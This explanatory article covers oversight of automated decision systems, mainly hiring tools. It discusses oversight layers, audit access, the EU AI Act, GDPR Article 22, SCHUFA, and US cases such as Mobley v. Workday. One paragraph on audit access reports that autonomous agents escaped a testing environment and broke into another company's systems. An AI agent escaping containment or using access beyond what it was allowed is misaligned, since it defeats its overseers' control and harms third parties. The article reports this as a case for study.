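# Oversight of automated decision systems: who checks them, and what access they need

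## What does it mean to oversee an automated decision system?

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people. Welfare agencies use such systems to check claims, banks to assess borrowers, employers to sift applicants and police forces to estimate the risk of violence. Overseeing one means watching how it works, judging whether it works as it should, and having the power to step in when it does not. Legislators now demand oversight in many of these fields. The term covers acts as different as a recruiter ignoring one score and a regulator inspecting source code.

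Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency, with tax office records, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice. This comparison doesn't require machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, counts systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that use AI. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the Robodebt notices, but many passed them on without checking them properly because management set targets for volume.

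In credit, one company often computes a score and another acts on it. A credit bureau rates how likely a borrower is to repay, and a bank then grants or refuses the loan. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can already be an automated decision, as Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. The process can therefore include an automated decision even when a bank clerk handles the last step.

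### A hiring case

In an invented example, a software company, the developer, builds a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 based on a recorded interview. An employer, the operator, buys the tool and uses it to score its own applicants, who are the affected persons. (The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer".) The employer's recruiter sees each score and decides whom to invite. The recruiter is the reviewer, the person who can accept or overrule the software's output. An outside auditor tests the tool for bias, and a city agency enforces the law that requires the test.

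New York City has had a law of this kind, Local Law 144, since 2021. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), an independent auditor must test a hiring tool for bias before its first use and every year after, and a summary of the result must be public. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per instance.

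*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar example that shows one way the tool in the invented case can go wrong. The system in that example transcribes what the applicant says, then evaluates the transcript using a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor audio garbles the transcript, more so when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the applicant's score.

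### Oversight and its neighbours

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and derive from this four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to make a relevant change, know enough to see when a change is needed and which one, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. Someone who lacks the power to make a change may see harm happening but cannot stop it. In 2020, for example, Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an External Advisory Group, but according to the EDPS the group had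 no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

An audit is a systematic check of a system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) also requires that the auditor be separate from the team that built the system, that the target be specific, and that the aim be to hold someone to account. An academic study of bias in a hypothetical hiring model would not meet these requirements. Diakopoulos (2026) notes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information, which other people then have to use. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted. If the auditor in the hiring case finds that the tool marks down non-native speakers, the developer, the employer or the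 agency must act on that finding before it protects anyone.

Accountability means that a person or organisation has to answer for what the system did and may face consequences. Oversight and accountability can each exist without the other. For example, a recruiter may quietly correct a hundred bad scores without anyone having to answer for them, and an employer may be fined for a tool that nobody was watching.

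An explanation gives reasons for an output, such as that an applicant scored 41 because the answers lacked relevant experience. It can help a reviewer judge the score and an applicant contest it, but it doesn't give either of them the power to change anything. It can also make a reviewer worse at spotting errors. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of machine recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy dropped significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

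### One person watching, or three layers

The EDPS defines oversight narrowly, as the active involvement of at least one trained person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. (The EDPS calls this person the "operator"; here that word means the employer or agency, and the person is the reviewer.) Its briefing concentrates on real-time oversight because this is the last point at which someone can stop a wrong output before it affects anybody. In the hiring case, this is when the recruiter looks at a score, before any rejection goes out. The EDPS accepts that people can also oversee a system before its launch, and it recommends audits afterwards.

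The reason is a good one, but a recruiter looking at a single score can miss a pattern across applicants. An applicant who scores 41 looks weak to the recruiter. The link between low scores and first language appears only when someone compares many applicants, which isn't part of the recruiter's job and which the recruiter may not be able to do.

Gaube and colleagues fill the gap by dividing oversight into at least three layers:

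- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. The overseer halts, changes or overrides one of them before it does harm.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with the system's behaviour over many cases. The overseer recalibrates, retrains or redesigns the system, or changes the way people work with it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual obligations, for example by ordering the developer to retrain a model after complaints.

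The recruiter belongs in the real-time layer. In Gaube and colleagues' example, a warning tool alerts the hiring manager to poor audio and a high rate of transcription errors, and the manager can then ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. The developer's engineers and any technicians the employer has belong in the systemic layer. They monitor benchmarks and fairness measures across groups of applicants and can switch the evaluation off. In the compliance layer, an officer at the employer judges whether a reported problem amounts to unfair treatment and can also stop the tool. The city agency fits this layer too because it does the same kind of work from outside by enforcing obligations, although Gaube and colleagues treat legal provisions as a wider layer around their three.

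The auditor supplies evidence to the systemic and compliance layers but belongs to neither, because it has no power to intervene. Applicants are not overseers in this scheme, although their complaints may be the first sign of a problem.

Layers of oversight only help if the overseers in them share information. A recruiter who notices three garbled transcripts in a week has to tell the technicians, because only they can check whether the three are part of a pattern. Adding overseers also makes it more likely that each will assume another is dealing with the problem. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in their hiring example, they found this risk between two formally designated overseers.

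### Does the recruiter oversee the tool at all?

Baum and Laux would first ask what happens if the recruiter does nothing. If no invitation or rejection goes out until the recruiter clicks "approve", the recruiter is a necessary step in the decision, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate. If the tool instead automatically rejects everyone who scores below 50, and the recruiter can pull an application back, the process runs without the recruiter, who can correct it from outside, like a switch. Baum and Laux reserve "oversight" for people in this second position who are also prepared and able to intervene. Someone who approves every score without thinking is part of the decision process, even if the employer calls that person a safeguard.

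One person may hold both roles, and in a small company there may be nobody else. Baum and Laux accept this but warn of conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Their main remedy is a second overseer in the systemic or compliance layer who does not depend on the recruiter's judgement.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) define control as what people and technical measures do before or during operation to prevent failures. They define oversight as either reviewing what has happened or working at the level of policy and governance. By these definitions, a recruiter who overrules a score before it takes effect is exercising control. The EDPS, in a document published within a few months of theirs, treats the same act as the central case of oversight.

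Manheim and Homewood also show why the dispute is hard to settle by looking at the facts. They describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. An observer can regard the inspector as overseeing the line or as part of a single system that includes it. Similarly, in hiring, the recruiter oversees the system if "the system" means the scoring software, but is a component if it means the whole process that turns applications into rejections, in which case somebody else has to check the recruiter too. The broad definition at the start of this section covers oversight at all these layers, so anyone who uses it has to state where the system ends.

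### Four things to name

An employer may truthfully announce that its hiring system "is overseen" and leave applicants knowing almost nothing. The claim is incomplete until the employer names who checks, what they check, with what access, and with what power to change or stop the system. For the invented case, the answers might look like this:

| Who checks | What they check | With what access | With what power |
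|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | One applicant's score | The score, the recording, a warning about poor audio | Set the score aside |
| Developer's engineers | The model, over many applicants | Code, training data, the model's internals | Retrain or withdraw the tool |
| Compliance officer | The employer's hiring process | Complaints, reports from recruiters and technicians | Stop using the tool |
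| Auditor | Differences in scores between groups | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Report the findings |
| City agency | Whether the employer obeys the law | Whatever the law lets it demand | Impose a fine |

Besides the recruiter, several kinds of checker may be involved. An internal auditor works for the organisation under audit. A hired auditor is an outside firm that the organisation engages. An independent investigator is a journalist, researcher or non-profit with no such contract. A certification body has official authority to confirm that a product meets legal requirements, and a regulator enforces the law itself. Papers label these checkers differently. Cen and Alur call a firm that a developer pays to test its tool an "external" auditor. Birhane and colleagues call it "internal" because it has a contract, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls it "second-party".

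An overseer may check a single output, the model, the whole decision process or the organisation. Finding no problem in one of these does not rule out problems in the others. In hiring, for example, a model might score men and women alike while the recruiter overrules low scores mainly for men, and a test of the model alone would miss this. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, looked at the process and found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases, as the EDPS reports. That figure, which no test of the software alone would have produced, could reflect a good tool or inattentive officers.

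Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access a checker can have. With black-box access, the checker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access includes the model's internals, such as its weights, the numbers set during training. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as code, training data, documents and the developer's own tests. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that an auditor needs enough data and computing power, and describe the struggle between auditors and companies over access as unresolved.

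A recent example comes from general-purpose AI. Autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

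Formal authority to override a system may have little effect in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to decide how much support each jobseeker would get. It sorted jobseekers into three categories, using data such as age, education and work history. Advisers had the authority to change a jobseeker's category, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The EDPS also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

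## Whom does the law make responsible for oversight?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, splits responsibility for oversight between the developer and the operator. An employer that uses a hiring tool will have to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These reviewers should be better equipped than the Polish advisers were. EU data protection law instead gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. American rules on automated hiring come mainly from states and cities, and place most duties on the employer.

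### What the AI Act covers, and from when

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can fall into this class through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes education, migration management and recruitment. The list covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so the scoring tool in the invented hiring case is high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

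An employer can't take its tool out of this class just by having a recruiter make the final decision. The Commission said so in draft guidelines in 2026, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the tool does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task.

Simple software may fall outside the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes the legal definition, under which an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate an output. Robodebt compared two income figures using a fixed rule, so it probably would not have qualified as an AI system.

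The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply to hiring and other Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed the duties because technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise and certify systems, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

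The Act also exempts high-risk systems that predate the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, under the amended Article 111 in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A private employer that installs the scoring tool in November 2027 and never updates it could keep using it without these duties. For systems intended for public authorities, developers and operators must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

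The Omnibus weakened a duty on staff competence that already applies. Developers and operators previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Article 14: the developer builds for oversight

The developer has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the operator to carry out, or do both. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must put the reviewer in a position to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

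- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar

In the hiring case, the developer might place the transcript beside the recording, flag poor audio, explain what a score of 41 measures, and let the recruiter disregard the score. A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The operator may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

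The Act mentions automation bias only among the developer's duties, which is awkward because the employer also affects how readily people defer to a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the developer controls the interface and the instructions, while the employer controls workload, training and working conditions. They argue that a warning notice that changes nobody's behaviour would not satisfy the Act, because the Act calls for effective oversight. They also think the employer's duty to provide training and support should extend to automation bias, which is plausible, although the Act doesn't mention the bias there.

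A breach would be hard to prove under either reading, because a recruiter who accepts one bad score may simply have made a mistake. An expert would need records of many decisions, and might look for time stamps showing that the recruiter approved scores too quickly to have considered them.

An employer may have to judge a hiring tool's results by a different standard from the developer's. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a developer states that its tool will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. An employer then invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men. This misses the developer's target, but the employer might still judge the process fair. To protect the candidates' rights, the person overseeing the tool would have to look to EU non-discrimination law, in which context has so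 far counted for more than statistics.

### Article 26: the operator supplies the people

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer must follow the developer's instructions for using the tool, assign oversight to suitable people and monitor the system's operation. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so far as it controls them. If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the developer may hold the logs instead. The employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

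Several of these duties would apply to garbled transcripts. An employer that runs the video interviews controls the recordings, so it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. Suppose recruiters report that bad audio is lowering non-native speakers' scores. Once the employer has reason to consider that the tool puts applicants' fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend the tool and inform the developer and the supervisory authority without undue delay, even if it has told recruiters to use their discretion.

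The employer is otherwise free to organise the work as it chooses. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. An employer could give a well-trained recruiter several hundred scores to check in a morning, and a regulator would then have to argue that this fell short of "the necessary support". The article places no personal duty on the recruiter. Banks satisfy the general monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules of financial services law.

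Much will depend on what the employer negotiates when it buys the tool. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) advises buyers to ask which logs they will receive, whether they can reconstruct a decision, and who can pause the system and how quickly.

### Article 25: when the operator becomes the developer

An employer can take on the developer's duties without writing any software. This happens in three situations, set out in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*:

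- The employer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which stays high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that rebrands the scoring tool as its own "TalentCheck" would be in the first situation. One that retrains the model on its own past hires might be in the second, depending on how far the change departs from what the developer originally assessed. An employer can easily end up in the third by accident. If its human resources department uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, the department has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, and the employer may have become the legal developer of a hiring system. It would then have to produce technical documentation, maintain a quality management system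 and complete a formal assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

The original developer must normally supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. But a developer does not have to provide this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a restriction could have to meet all of the developer's duties without much of the information it needs to do so.

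Overseers can also lack information when everyone follows the rules. Many hiring tools contain a general-purpose model from another company. The firm that builds the hiring tool remains responsible for the tool's compliance, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), but it depends on the model's maker for technical facts. If the firm can't get some of those facts, it can't pass them on to the employer, whose recruiters then oversee a system that nobody has fully described to them. Article 25 requires the tool's developer and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and access they will share, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

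Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper difficulty with AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The Act's scheme depends on clear roles and on knowing a system's limits when it goes into use. If an employer asks a general assistant to "find someone for this job" and the assistant starts ranking applicants by itself, it is unclear who changed the assistant's purpose.

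### Article 27: some operators assess the effect on rights

Before first using a high-risk system, some operators must assess how it could affect fundamental rights. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and operators that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment covers how and how often the operator will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, how humans will oversee it, and what will happen if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The operator then reports the results to the supervisory authority.

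A public hospital that uses a scoring tool to recruit nurses must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but an ordinary private company that uses the same tool doesn't have to. A private clinic may have to, because the European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists healthcare, education, social services and housing among the areas in which private bodies can provide public services. The duty depends on what kind of organisation uses the tool, so two applicants with the same score from the same software can have different protection.

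National governments may be able to narrow this difference. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public-sector operators, which member states may exceed, while the developer's duties are the same across the EU.

### GDPR Article 22: decisions that are "solely automated"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so it already covers employers that are waiting for the AI Act to apply. It also covers software that follows fixed rules. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the operator relies on a contract or on consent,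 the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies if a hiring tool automatically rejects everyone who scores below 50, but not if a recruiter considers each application and makes up their own mind. Having someone merely click "approve" does not take a decision outside the article. DLA Piper notes that European data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by a person with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

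Under the AI Act, a recruiter's involvement is one of the applicant's protections, but it can also remove the applicant's right to contest the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. That right applies only to solely automated decisions, which excludes any decision with real human involvement. An employer therefore has a reason to overstate its recruiters' influence.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Responsibility was harder to assign in credit scoring, because the score and the refusal came from different companies. A bank refused a loan to a person identified only as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it had used. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection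 commissioner of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, OQ went to court, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

The Court ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to repay. The calculation was automated, and it significantly affected OQ because, according to the Wiesbaden court's findings, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Article 22 therefore applies to the scorer when the client "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract.

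The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted, the bank would have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, but it could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would owe OQ nothing under Article 22. The ruling places the responsibility with the company that has the information. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

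SCHUFA calculates scores for its own business, but a hiring software company often processes applicants' data on an employer's behalf, in which case the employer remains answerable under the GDPR. The ruling still matters to such an employer, because involving a recruiter may no longer keep the process outside Article 22 if the recruiter nearly always follows the score. The Court gave no percentage for how often is too often, so it remains unclear whether a rate of agreement like that of the Spanish police with VioGén would be too high.

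### What "meaningful human involvement" means in Britain

British law now explicitly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced this test when it replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement qualify.

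A recruiter who approves every score without reading it would probably fail this test, and one who watches the recordings and sometimes departs from the score would probably pass. The case is less clear for a recruiter who glances at each file and nearly always agrees. The more the employer relies on a profile such as the interview score, the harder it is to call that recruiter's part meaningful.

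The British reform also lets organisations take solely automated decisions more freely than the EU's rule does, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A person often reviews an application only after it has been rejected, and only if the applicant asks.

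### Duties on employers in the United States

New York City's bias-audit law binds the employer, regardless of who built the tool. Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, instead required both developers and operators to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give operators documentation about the system's uses, data and risks. Operators had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and notify the people affected. Rejected applicants would receive reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible.

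These duties applied whenever the system was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, so they still applied when a recruiter was involved, whereas a recruiter's involvement can take a decision outside Article 22. Legislators later moved the act's start from February to June 2026, and in the 2026 session they took up a narrower replacement centred on notices, correction of data and human review. The 2024 text shows how Colorado first divided responsibility, but an employer would need to check the current statute before treating any of it as binding.

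California has two sets of rules with different thresholds. One, from the state's privacy agency, covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside these rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is more precise than the European or British one. By 1 January 2027, businesses already using such technology for important decisions must give notice before use, explain the technology's role on request and offer an opt-out. An employer need not offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a qualified person or, for some hiring tools, if the tool works as intended and does not discriminate unlawfully. Businesses that supply the technology must give their business customers the facts they need for their own risk assessments.

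The state's Civil Rights Council took a wider approach in employment rules that have applied since October 2025. They cover software that only helps a person decide, even if a recruiter reviews its output carefully. Existing discrimination law applies to the result, and employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The rules do not require bias testing, but whether an employer tested, and how well, can count for or against it in a dispute. They also treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, a point at issue in the federal lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*.

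### Who must do what

| Regime | Developer | Operator | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (hiring tools: from December 2027) | Design the system so that people can oversee it; supply instructions | Assign competent reviewers; monitor; suspend the tool if it puts rights at risk; in some cases assess effects on rights | How much time a reviewer gets per case; who measures whether reviewers catch errors |
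| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Same duties as an operator if it produces, for its own business, a score on which clients draw strongly | Have a legal ground for solely automated decisions; offer human intervention and a way to contest | Quality of human review once it is meaningful; how much reliance on a score is too much |
| UK rules since February 2026 | No separate duty to design for oversight | Inform people; allow representations, human intervention and contest | What "meaningful" requires, unless ministers specify it |
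| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | Take reasonable care; document uses and risks | Take reasonable care; assess impact; give notice, reasons and an appeal | Any check by an outsider |
| California privacy rules (existing uses: by January 2027) | Give business customers facts for risk assessments | Give notice and explanations; offer an opt-out or qualify for an exception | Checks on reviewers after the employer has declared them qualified |
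| California employment rules | Possible liability as the employer's agent | Avoid unlawful discrimination; keep records for four years | Who must test for bias, and how often |

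## Why does responsibility slip between developer, operator and user?

Overseeing a system requires knowledge of what it does, the power to change it, and a reason to use that power. Sterz and colleagues want one person to have all three. In practice, different parties often have them, and the laws on oversight mostly do not change this.

In the hiring case, the developer knows what data the model learned from and how it performs on test recordings, but may not know that many of this employer's candidates speak English as a second language and record their answers on old phones. The employer knows this but sees only the scores, because it bought the tool without access to the model. The recruiter can set aside any single score but sees too few to spot a pattern.

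The parties with power also have little reason to look for mistakes. When the tool wrongly rejects a good candidate, the employer hires someone else and never learns of the mistake, so it doesn't complain to the developer. A recruiter who replays a recording to check a garbled transcript falls behind on the day's files. The applicant has the best reason to object but sees only a rejection email. Lawsuits over such tools are rare, partly because many applicants don't know that an employer used one, according to experts cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

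If the audio problem lasts a year, the developer might say it warned about sound quality in the instructions. The employer might say it followed the instructions, and the recruiter might claim to have overruled every score that looked odd. All three may be telling the truth, even though several hundred people never had a fair chance at the job.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had little influence on the outcome. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats those who objected like those who pushed the decision through.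 He proposed judging each official separately and holding them responsible if their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

The way an organisation divides work can give everyone an excuse, because each person may lack either the knowledge or the power to act differently. In the hiring case, the developer says it knew nothing about the applicants, and the recruiter says they had a quota to meet. These excuses have limits. For example, ignorance does not excuse an employer that could have asked for error rates by first language but chose not to.

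Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. No single person's mistake explains the injuries. The software contained errors, the manufacturer had left out hardware safety locks, and hospital staff had grown used to frequent error messages.

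Nissenbaum proposed strict liability, among other remedies. Under it, a producer pays for the harm a defective product causes even if nobody can prove carelessness. This helps with the problem of many hands because the victim doesn't have to prove who knew what. It also gives the developer a reason to find out how its customers use the product. But Nissenbaum distinguished liability from accountability, because a company can pay compensation without anyone answering for what they did.

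Strict liability also covers only the harms that legislators choose to include. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to software, but it compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Its preamble states that discrimination does not by itself trigger liability. An applicant who lost an interview because of a garbled transcript would receive no compensation under the directive.

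### Suppliers behind the supplier

The developer in the hiring case may buy speech recognition from one company, a language model from another and server space from a third. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call such arrangements algorithmic supply chains in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). Each company can usually see only its neighbours in the chain, a limit the paper calls the company's "accountability horizon".

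This makes responsibility harder to assign than it was among Thompson's officials, who all worked for one government. The employer may not know that the speech recognition company exists, yet an update to that company's model may change applicants' scores even if neither the developer nor the employer changes anything.

Contracts can help large buyers assign responsibility. A large employer can require the developer to give notice of changes, provide access to logs and cover certain losses (an indemnity). A firm with 200 staff generally has to accept the standard terms, and a small developer that buys from a large cloud company may have to as well. An indemnity moves money between companies after a claim, but applicants are not parties to the contract and must first find out that they have grounds for a claim.

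### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes blame falls on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of the companies behind it.

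One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand, which they had little practice doing at that altitude. They made serious mistakes, which were the focus of much of the public discussion. Elish draws attention to the design and training that had made such mistakes likely.

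If an employer's written procedure states that "a human makes the final decision", both the employer and the developer can cite that sentence to shift responsibility to the recruiter when something goes wrong. The recruiter had authority over each score, but no one provided the time or data needed to find a pattern across the scores.

Elish's idea explains who tends to get blamed inside an organisation or in the press better than it explains who pays damages. In *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), the federal appeals court for the western United States held that supervisors are not personally liable under the main federal laws on job discrimination. The court reasoned that an employer that has to pay damages will quickly correct its staff. A recruiter in California might therefore lose their job over a biased tool, but would not owe applicants damages under those laws. Blame can also fall on those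 in charge. In its 2023 report, the royal commission on Robodebt directed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials, not the staff who had passed on the notices.

The person nearest the decision sometimes deserves part of the blame, as when a recruiter has enough time, training and information but still approves everything unread.

### Automation bias: one party's duty, another's workplace

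Laux and Ruschemeier trace this mismatch to EU product safety law, which legislators used as the model for the Act. That law places most duties on the manufacturer. This works for a circular saw, because the blade guard works the same way in every workshop. But a warning against trusting the score too much may work when a recruiter has ten files to review and fail when there are three hundred.

The duty could also push developers to make reviewers too distrustful of the system. A developer that fears a fine for over-reliance can display doubts beside every score, so that reviewers reject more scores, including correct ones. The developer loses little, but the employer loses good recommendations, and some applicants miss interviews they should have had.

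Laux and Ruschemeier want to extend the duty to the employer and have the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. Joint duties would at least stop an employer from treating automation bias as only the developer's problem. They would not settle who is responsible in a particular case, because when a recruiter approves a garbled score, the developer can blame the recruiter's workload and the employer can blame the interface.

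Under data protection law, organisations that together determine why and how to process personal data share responsibility as "joint controllers". Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that this usually won't apply to the developer of a hiring tool and the employer using it. A developer that only supplies the tool has no influence over how a particular employer processes its applicants' data, so the two don't share responsibility unless a specific contract makes them do so.

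### *Mobley v. Workday*: assigning responsibility afterwards

Where legislation leaves responsibility unclear, a court may have to assign it after the harm has occurred. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs from 2017 onwards at companies that used screening software from Workday. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job that, he says, had the same requirements as the contract role he already held at the same company. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

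Workday replied that it sells software and is not covered by federal discrimination laws, which apply to employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). These laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. An outside company can become an agent when employers delegate their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this, because the software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

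Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. If the vendor was not liable as an agent either, it appeared that nobody would be liable. This is an example of the problem of many hands, because the company that knows about the discrimination is not the one doing the hiring.

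The theory does not cover every software company. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects those over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally because it lacked facts about intent. She also dismissed a claim that Workday had aided discrimination by employers, because Mobley had not named any employer that discriminated or alleged that Workday knew of such conduct, but she allowed him to amend it. The disparate impact claims survived. These concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent, so Mobley has to show that the software caused the disparity, but not what anyone knew. At this early stage, Lin accepted his rejections across many industries, their timing and his allegations about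 biased training data as enough to infer a causal link. An employer that saw only its own rejection of Mobley could not have noticed this pattern.

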